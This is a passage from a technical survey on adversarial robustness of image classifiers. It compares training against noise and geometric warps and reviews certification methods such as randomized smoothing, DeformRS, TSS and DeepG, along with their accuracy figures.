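| Noise, then rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
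| Rotations, then noise | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Gradually harder noise and rotations | 65.0% | 36.0% | 61.4% |

Noise training lowered accuracy by 13 points on the original images but by only one point on rotated images. Training on rotations barely lowered accuracy under noise of 8/255, because ordinary networks already have almost no accuracy under that noise. The conflict appears when one network is trained to be robust to both noise and rotations. Training on them one after the other fails because the later training erases the effect of the earlier training.

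The last row shows a curriculum that Kamath and colleagues call CuSP. It trains the network on rotated images with added noise, and raises both the noise budget and the rotation range each time the learning rate drops. This beats using the full noise budget and rotation range from the start on all three measures, but the network is still about 9 points worse against noise than the noise specialist and 22 points worse on rotated images than the rotation specialist.

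Kamath and colleagues also note that if noise fools an exactly invariant network, transforming the noisy image cannot correct the label, because the transformation never changes the network's output. A network that is not invariant may recover the right label. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, turned this into a defence for vision-language models. One such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scores 48.6% on questions about text in clean pictures and 10.9% under noise of 4/255. Slightly shifting, rotating or rescaling each noisy image first raises the score to 40.4%, and smoothing the image as well raises it to 42.4%. The full defence lowers the score on clean images to 45.8%.

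The model's image encoder cuts the picture into patches 14 pixels wide and processes them all with the same weights. A shift of 3 pixels changes the noise's position within the patches and greatly weakens the attack. Shifts of 14 or 28 pixels, which keep the noise aligned with the patches, help much less. The defence works best against attackers who don't account for it when computing the noise. Attacks that average over many possible shifts and smoothings partly overcome it, though accuracy stays above that of the undefended model.

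### Free-form warps and rotations

Much of the disagreement about noise training comes from grouping different warps together. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) tested free-form warps, which move each pixel separately, and affine warps, which include rotations, shifts and rescalings. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over several attack strengths.

| Training | Noise | Free-form warps | Affine warps |
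|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
| Noise | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Both kinds of warp | 12.1% | 83.6% | 41.0% |
| All attacks, equal weights | 49.7% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
| All attacks, Pareto weights | 51.7% | 80.4% | 66.4% |

Noise training raised accuracy against free-form warps from 14% to 38% on MNIST and from 35% to 88% on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs. This agrees with the ADef results on MNIST. It also agrees with the StAdv results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the attack fooled ordinary networks nearly every time but noise-trained ones at most half the time.

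The free-form attack of Sun and colleagues limits the size of each displacement but not how much neighbouring displacements differ, so it mostly rearranges pixels near edges. Small enough displacements change pixel values only slightly, and a network trained on noise is robust to such changes. A 30° rotation changes pixel values far more than the usual limits on noise allow. This difference probably explains why noise training protects against the free-form attack but not against rotation, though nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the two when they change pixel values by the same amount.

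The fall from 57.3% to 18.9% for affine warps is less reliable. Sun and colleagues searched for these warps with gradients, which Engstrom and colleagues found to be a poor method for rotations and shifts. The ordinary network's accuracy under the worst affine warps may therefore be well below 57.3%, and the noise-trained network may score lower only because its gradients are easier to follow. It is also odd that training on both kinds of warp lowered accuracy under affine warps on CIFAR-10 but raised it on the other two datasets.

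The last row of the table uses Pareto optimality. A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network does better on one measure without doing worse on another. Sun and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the losses for original images, noise, free-form warps and affine warps. Their program adjusts these weights throughout training to make the four weighted losses as equal as possible, while holding the weighted total of the three attack losses at a chosen level.

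Adjusting the weights improved on equal weights by at most 2 points per attack. It helped more when the training noise was very strong, at 16/255. Equal weights then gave only 56.4% accuracy on original images, while one version with adjusted weights reached 79.7%. That version also gained 16 points against affine warps but lost 5 points against each of the other two attacks. These are the best combinations that Sun and colleagues found by training, so a better network may exist.

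### Robust to changes that matter

A network can also be too stable, keeping the same label when a small change alters what a person sees. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such changes in MNIST digits. For each of 100 digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, chose the one closest to the original, and moved the original towards it within an ℓ∞ budget. They also edited 50 digits by hand. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of the people labelling the image agreed on a new digit. At a budget of 0.4, 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the manual ones succeeded.

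Networks trained to resist noise failed on the edited images more often than ordinary networks did. Among successful edits at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the human label on 33% of images, while a network trained on PGD noise of up to 0.3 agreed on none.

One of the networks they tested came with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any noise of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic edits made within this limit, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the manual edits, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that noise of up to 0.4 never changes the right answer.

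Warps and noise conflict for any classifier when a slightly rotated 3 lies within the noise budget of some 5. The classifier must call that image a 3 to resist rotation and a 5 to resist noise. With smaller budgets, the rotated 3s and noisy 5s may not overlap, and a classifier could then in principle resist both. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on small rotations and shifts together with noise became harder as the noise budget grew. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the edited digits, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

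A better measure of distance would avoid the conflict, but finding one is as hard as finding a perfect classifier. If images with the same meaning were always closer together than images with different meanings, giving each image the label of its nearest labelled example would always be correct.

The evidence for photographs is weaker. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which noise of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print and noise of 32/255 blended one CIFAR-10 class into another. Both exceed the usual budget of 8/255.

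### On the manifold and off it

Resisting noise and resisting warps could be largely separate problems if noise mostly moves an image off the data manifold and small warps mostly keep it there. Stutz and colleagues tested a version of this idea by searching for adversarial examples on the manifold. Where they had to approximate the manifold, they used a generator network, which turns a short list of numbers, the code, into an image that resembles the training data. Changing the code moves the image along the approximate manifold.

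Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the data manifold, and networks that resisted these examples better also classified ordinary test images more accurately. Training on the examples improved ordinary accuracy. For a given network, more training data improved accuracy without reducing robustness to ordinary adversarial noise. They conclude that noise robustness and accuracy do not necessarily conflict, and that robustness on the manifold is closely tied to accuracy on new images.

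If so, training against warps that preserve the label should improve ordinary accuracy, and for small warps it often does. Rowe and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.7% to 94.9% by training on rotations and shifts. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) argues that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is fundamentally different for spatial transformations because they form groups. In experiments by Kamath and colleagues, rotations by any angle lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 85.0%, but these rotations probably leave the manifold, since CIFAR-10 contains few upside-down cars.

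Even on the manifold, a low error rate does not guarantee robustness. If a classifier's errors form a cap on a sphere, perturbations of 6% of the norm raise a 1% error rate to more than 80% in 3,072 dimensions, but only to about 1.7% in 10 dimensions. The link Stutz and colleagues found is therefore plausible if the manifold has few dimensions, as most estimates suggest for digits and small photographs, but the link could be much weaker for more varied images.

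The manifold also covers fewer images than people can recognise. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not include their edited digits. The number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and still works under noise of 0.4, although it has little to do with whether a shape is an 8. A network that relies on such a feature can be accurate and robust everywhere on the manifold and still misclassify a digit that people can read.

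## Certificates for a single image

The theorems about scattering networks and convolutional kernels cover every image, but their constants are unknown or far too large to give a useful guarantee for a particular photograph. Certificates give usable numbers, though each applies to only one image and one classifier.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, the most scalable method, builds a new classifier from a network and certifies the new classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the sharpest form of the method's guarantee. To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on the noisy image to get a label, and repeats this many times. It then returns the most common label.

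Let p_A be the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy and p_B that of the runner-up. Write z(p) for the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p. The smoothed classifier then gives x + r the same label as x whenever

‖r‖₂ < R = (σ/2) · ( z(p_A) − z(p_B) ).

Suppose σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9. The other labels share the remaining 0.1, so p_B is at most 0.1. Since z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28, the radius R is at least 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

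The proof is based on the worst network consistent with these probabilities. Adding r to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all networks that give the top label to 90% of the original cloud, the one that gives it to the smallest share of the shifted cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to r. That share is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below 1.28 − ‖r‖₂/σ. It is 61% at ‖r‖₂ = 0.5, still a majority, and 50% at ‖r‖₂ = 0.64. The real network might be this worst one, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

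The result can also be stated in a form similar to the stability theorems. If p(x) is a label's share of the vote at x, then changing the image by r changes z(p(x)) by at most ‖r‖₂/σ. The gap between two labels' values of z therefore shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of ‖r‖₂, and dividing the gap by this rate gives R.

None of this depends on the network's size or design, but a program can only estimate p_A by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually 0.1%. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), a paper on deterministic certificates, calls smoothing "inherently unsound" for this reason. The objection is correct, but a much lower failure rate reduces the certified radius only slightly. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the largest provable radius is 3.8σ at a failure rate of one in a thousand and 3.6σ at one in a million.

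Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. These radii are too small to cover most warps. Shifting a white disc with a radius of 10 pixels by a quarter of a pixel changes the image by about 3.2 in ℓ2 distance.

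### Noise on the displacement field

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, keep the vote but move the noise from the pixel values to their positions. Each copy of the image reads every pixel from a randomly displaced point. The same proof then applies in the space of displacement fields, and the label is safe for every field τ with

‖τ‖₂ < (σ/2) · ( z(p_A) − z(p_B) ),

where ‖τ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all squared displacements.

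This covers every kind of warp, smooth or rough, but the norm combines the movement of every pixel. Shifting a whole 32 × 32 image by one pixel gives a norm of √1024 = 32. The method certified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2 pixels. A warp within that radius can move a single pixel by two pixels or the whole image by a sixteenth of a pixel. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that such certificates cover only imperceptible warps.

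Their second version puts the noise on the few parameters of a chosen family of warps: one for a rotation, two for a shift, six for an affine warp. For rotations it draws angles uniformly between −λ and λ. An attacker's rotation by θ slides this interval along by θ, which replaces a share |θ|/(2λ) of the angles. The top label can lose at most that share of the vote and the runner-up can gain at most that share, so the label is safe if

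|θ| < λ · (p_A − p_B).

With λ = 90°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, that allows any rotation of less than 72°.

| Certified set | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations (up to 30° on MNIST, 10° on the others) | 96.9% | 91.8% | 39.0% |
| Rescaling (up to 20%, or 15% on ImageNet) | 98.7% | 90.3% | 42.8% |
| Shifts of up to 5 pixels | 99.2% | 88.8% | 48.2% |

Alfarra and colleagues trained separate networks for each row and reported results for the best noise level. A single network with noise on all six affine parameters certified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images against any combination of a 10° rotation, a 20% rescaling and a shift of about 5 pixels. Alfarra and colleagues also certified images against smooth ripples built from eight cosine coefficients, but it is hard to tell how much visible distortion a given radius in these coefficients represents.

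A certificate can be too large. At least 80% of MNIST digits had a certificate for rotations up to 100°. But a 6 rotated 90° one way can look like a 9 rotated 90° the other way, so no classifier should have such a certificate for both the 6 and the 9.

DeformRS adds the attacker's displacement to the noise and then warps the original image once. This fits an attacker who controls the settings of a rendering program, but a classifier that receives an already rotated photograph can only rotate it again.

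### Rotating twice

Two rotations by 15° do not give exactly the same picture as one rotation by 30°, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. The smoothing proof for angles needs them to be equal. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, deal with the difference directly. If T_β is a rotation by β with interpolation, the error is

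e = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_(β+γ)(x).

The method finds a number E that ‖e‖₂ rarely exceeds, then uses ordinary pixel smoothing to make the classifier robust to noise of size E. This takes two nested votes, one over angles and one over pixel noise at each angle. On MNIST, using 200 angles with 10,000 noisy copies each requires two million network evaluations, or about 22 seconds, per image.

Interpolation also limits what a defender can conclude about an image that an attacker may already have altered. With additive noise, a certificate of radius r around the received image x′ covers the original if the attacker changed it by less than r, so the classifier gives both images the same label. This argument fails for rotation because, after interpolation, rotating x′ back does not restore the original. Most geometric certificates therefore start from a clean test image, and they support only a statistical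 expectation about new images.

Fischer and colleagues also built a version that works from the received image. For every pixel, it computes a range that must contain the original value, whatever the rotation angle was, and bounds the interpolation error over all originals within these ranges. They attacked MNIST digits with rotations of up to 10° and proved that the label matched the original's for 81% of the attacked images. They report this test only for MNIST, and the computed ranges can be loose.

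Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) avoid the nested vote in *TSS*. Shifts by whole pixels with reflected borders compose exactly, so the method can smooth over shifts directly. For rotations, they use pixel smoothing to certify an ℓ2 ball around a copy of the image rotated to each angle in a grid. They then prove that the image at every angle between grid points falls inside one of these balls.

That last step needs a bound on how fast the pixels change with the angle. The program computes a constant L for the image and compares the rotated copies on a much finer grid of angles. Between two neighbouring angles on this grid, the squared distance to a rotated copy cannot exceed the average of its values at those two angles by more than L times the spacing between them. On CIFAR-10, one setting uses 556 angles and divides each gap into about 200 steps, but the network's votes are needed only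 at the 556 angles. The grid search of Engstrom and colleagues had no such bound, so it could miss a failure between grid points.

Li and colleagues also attacked their own certified networks. For rotations of up to 30° on ImageNet, they certified 30.4% of images, and their strongest attack left 37.8% correctly classified, so the true accuracy under such rotations lies between those figures. An undefended network kept 37.0% under the same kind of attack, so the certified network was hardly more resistant to known attacks. For rescaling by up to 30%, the undefended network did better, keeping 49.8% against the certified network's 36.4%. On CIFAR-10, the certified network did much better under rotations of up to 30°, keeping 69.4% against the undefended network's 21.4%.

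*GSmooth* (2022) points out that the methods of Fischer and Li work only for transformations simple enough to analyse in this way.

### Certificates without sampling

Deterministic methods follow the whole set of warped images through the network. The best known is DeepG (Balunović et al., 2019). For each pixel, it finds one linear function of the rotation angle that stays below the pixel's value over the whole range of angles, and another that stays above it. It fits these lines at sampled angles and uses a bound on the slope to make them valid in between. It then carries the bounds through the network layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other label's score, the certificate holds with no chance of error.

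The lines matter because all pixels share one angle. A method that gives each pixel a separate range of values must also cover pictures in which one pixel has its value at +10° and its neighbour has its value at −10°. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, Li and colleagues report certified accuracies of 20.2% with separate ranges and 62.5% with DeepG. For rotations of up to 30°, the figures are 0% and 10.6%.

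| Rotation certificate | MNIST, 30° | CIFAR-10, 10° | CIFAR-10, 30° | ImageNet, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balunović and colleagues (deterministic) | 87.0% | 62.5% | 10.6% | – |
| Fischer and colleagues | 90% | 37% | 22% | 16% (random attacks only) |
| Li and colleagues | 97.4% (50°) | 70.6% | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 96.9% | 91.8% | at least 80% | 39.0% (10°) |

The rows use different networks and training, and the last one assumes the attacker who controls a single warp. (Alfarra and colleagues credit DeepG with 87.8% on CIFAR-10 at 10°, but Fischer and Li both give about 62.5%.)

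DeepG is slow. According to Fischer and colleagues, it took 35 seconds per MNIST image for 30° rotations and 263 seconds for shifts of up to 2 pixels, for which it certified 76.3% of images. More time raised the share certified for rotations to 97%. For rescaling by up to 30%, it certified 85.0% of images on MNIST but none on CIFAR-10. DeepG does not scale to ImageNet or to networks like ResNet-50. Exact verifiers, which decide every case, had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations by 2019, even for additive noise.

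Later work tightens the bounds with the same approach. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces the straight lines with lines made of several straight segments, which follow the pixel values more closely. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA moved the computation to graphics processors and report better precision and speed than earlier methods.

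Ruoss and colleagues certify free-form warps in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020). They limit each component of every displacement to δ, and the difference between neighbouring displacements to γ. If brightness rises by 0.1 per pixel from left to right and δ is half a pixel, two neighbours can move a whole pixel relative to each other, and the brightness step between them can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. With γ = 0.25, the step stays between 0.075 and 0.125. If a network's prediction holds only when the step is at least 0.05, it can be certified only with the limit γ.

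To use γ, the program bounds each pixel's value by planes in the two components of its displacement, which turns a limit on the displacement field into a limit on the image. If γ = 0.25 applies both horizontally and vertically, the pixel-grid version of ‖∇τ‖∞ is at most 0.5, the limit in Mallat's theorem and in Theorem 7 of Bietti and Mairal. But according to Alfarra and colleagues, the optimisation problems the method has to solve restrict it to small networks and datasets.

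### Using a known symmetry

Rotation certificates usually assume that the network might change its answer under rotation. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) instead starts from a provably invariant network and uses the invariance to certify other perturbations. If a classifier is invariant to a group and keeps its label throughout a set of inputs, such as a certified ball, it also keeps that label on every transformed copy of the set. The certificate therefore covers the union of these copies. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so smoothing preserves invariance to rotations, translations and permutations.

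The data are point clouds, which are lists of points in space such as those a laser scanner records. If all 1,000 points in a cloud move by 0.1 in the same direction, the change has a norm of 3.2, far outside a typical certified ball. For a translation-invariant network, the only change that matters is what remains after subtracting the average movement, which is zero in this case.

For translations, Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that no better certificate exists without more information about the network. A stronger one does exist for rotations, and its worst-case classifier compares two group-averaged Gaussian kernels, a construction also used in invariant kernel methods. In one artificial case with very small inputs, it raised the certified radius from 0.4 to 0.73, but on real point clouds it had almost no advantage. When they perturbed clouds by noise of norm 0.1 and then rotated them,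 ordinary smoothing certified almost nothing at 2°, while the enlarged ball certified nearly as many clouds at 10° as at 0°. The stronger certificate certified no additional clouds in this test.

They did not study images, where interpolation prevents exact invariance to most rotations. But cyclic shifts only permute pixels, so the argument also applies to a network that is exactly invariant to them. A ball of radius 0.64 around a 32 × 32 image would become 1,024 balls, one around each cyclic shift.

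### Smoothing along a learned manifold

All these methods need someone to choose the family of warps in advance. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, estimate the natural variations from data instead. For each image x, they find its 500 nearest neighbours in the training set and compute the principal directions in which these neighbours differ. They then add noise that is larger along directions where the neighbours vary more and zero outside the space spanned by the principal directions. Rescaling each direction by its standard deviation makes the noise equally large in all of them, so the usual proof certifies a ball of radius r in the rescaled coordinates. In pixel space, this ball is an ellipsoid that extends r standard deviations along each principal direction.

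On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, they certified a network that detects smiles. At σ = 1, manifold smoothing had a certified accuracy of 86% and ordinary smoothing 45%, because the latter answered "no smile" for everything. That comparison is uneven, since ordinary noise at this σ is more than six times as large. Niazi and colleagues therefore ran fairer baselines:

| Noise at σ = 1 | Certified accuracy |
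|---|---|
| Ordinary, all pixels | 45% |
| Ordinary, reduced to the same size as manifold noise | 47% |
| Same size, equal in all principal directions | 82% |
| Manifold noise | 86% |

Most of the gain comes from restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions. The pattern also held for labelling the parts of a face pixel by pixel, where 84.3% of pixels were certified at σ = 0.5, compared with 26.9%. That comparison does not correct for noise size, and the main classification results use only 100 test images.

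The certified changes are much smaller than the altered mouths and hair in the paper's pictures. With 100 noisy copies per image, r cannot exceed about 1.5 at σ = 1. In the same rescaled units, the neighbours lie at a root-mean-square distance of at least 22 from x, so a typical neighbour is far outside the ellipsoid. The pictures show the noise, whose typical length is also about 22.

The vote is constant on whatever ellipsoid the neighbours produce, so the proof holds even if the manifold estimate is wrong. It does not establish that the ellipsoid contains natural variations. Niazi and colleagues prove that the ellipsoid approaches an ideal one if the data lie on a smooth surface and the neighbours are close together compared with the surface's curvature. With n training images on an m-dimensional surface, the distance to the kth neighbour scales like (k/n)^(1/m). For k = 500, n = 200,000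 and m = 20, this factor is 0.74, compared with 1 for the whole dataset, so the neighbours are hardly local.

The ellipsoid also does not contain every small warp. It lies in a space of at most 499 dimensions, while the images have 150,528 pixel values, and moving within it adds or subtracts weighted differences between other faces. Shifting a picture slightly generally produces an image outside that space. The method therefore suits aligned faces, and Niazi and colleagues say that applying it to ordinary photographs needs further work.

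The proof also does not cover the label that a deployed system would return for a changed image z. The certificate keeps the noise fixed at the shape computed for x, but the system would find the neighbours of z and use a different noise shape.

### Where the constants come from

Smoothing and the kernel theory both compare a margin with a limit on how fast the scores can change. In the kernel theory, the limit for warps contains the norm ‖f‖ and the constant C₁, and the proof's value for C₁ is too large to be useful. In smoothing, the noise sets the limit at 1/σ for any network, so smoothing can certify 10° rotations for most CIFAR-10 images.

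A smoothing certificate may need 100,000 evaluations of the network for each image, whereas the architectural bounds need none. The certificate also applies to the network's vote over randomly perturbed copies of the image, rather than to the network itself.

The architectural bounds and smoothing also measure a warp differently. A shift has ∇τ = 0, so it adds little to the architectural bounds, but its ‖τ‖₂, which smoothing uses, grows with the size of the image. Smoothing therefore gives useful certificates for warps with few parameters but is of little use for free-form ones. Ruoss and colleagues certify free-form fields with small derivatives, the kind the architectural theorems describe, but nobody has yet reported such a certificate for an ImageNet-sized network.
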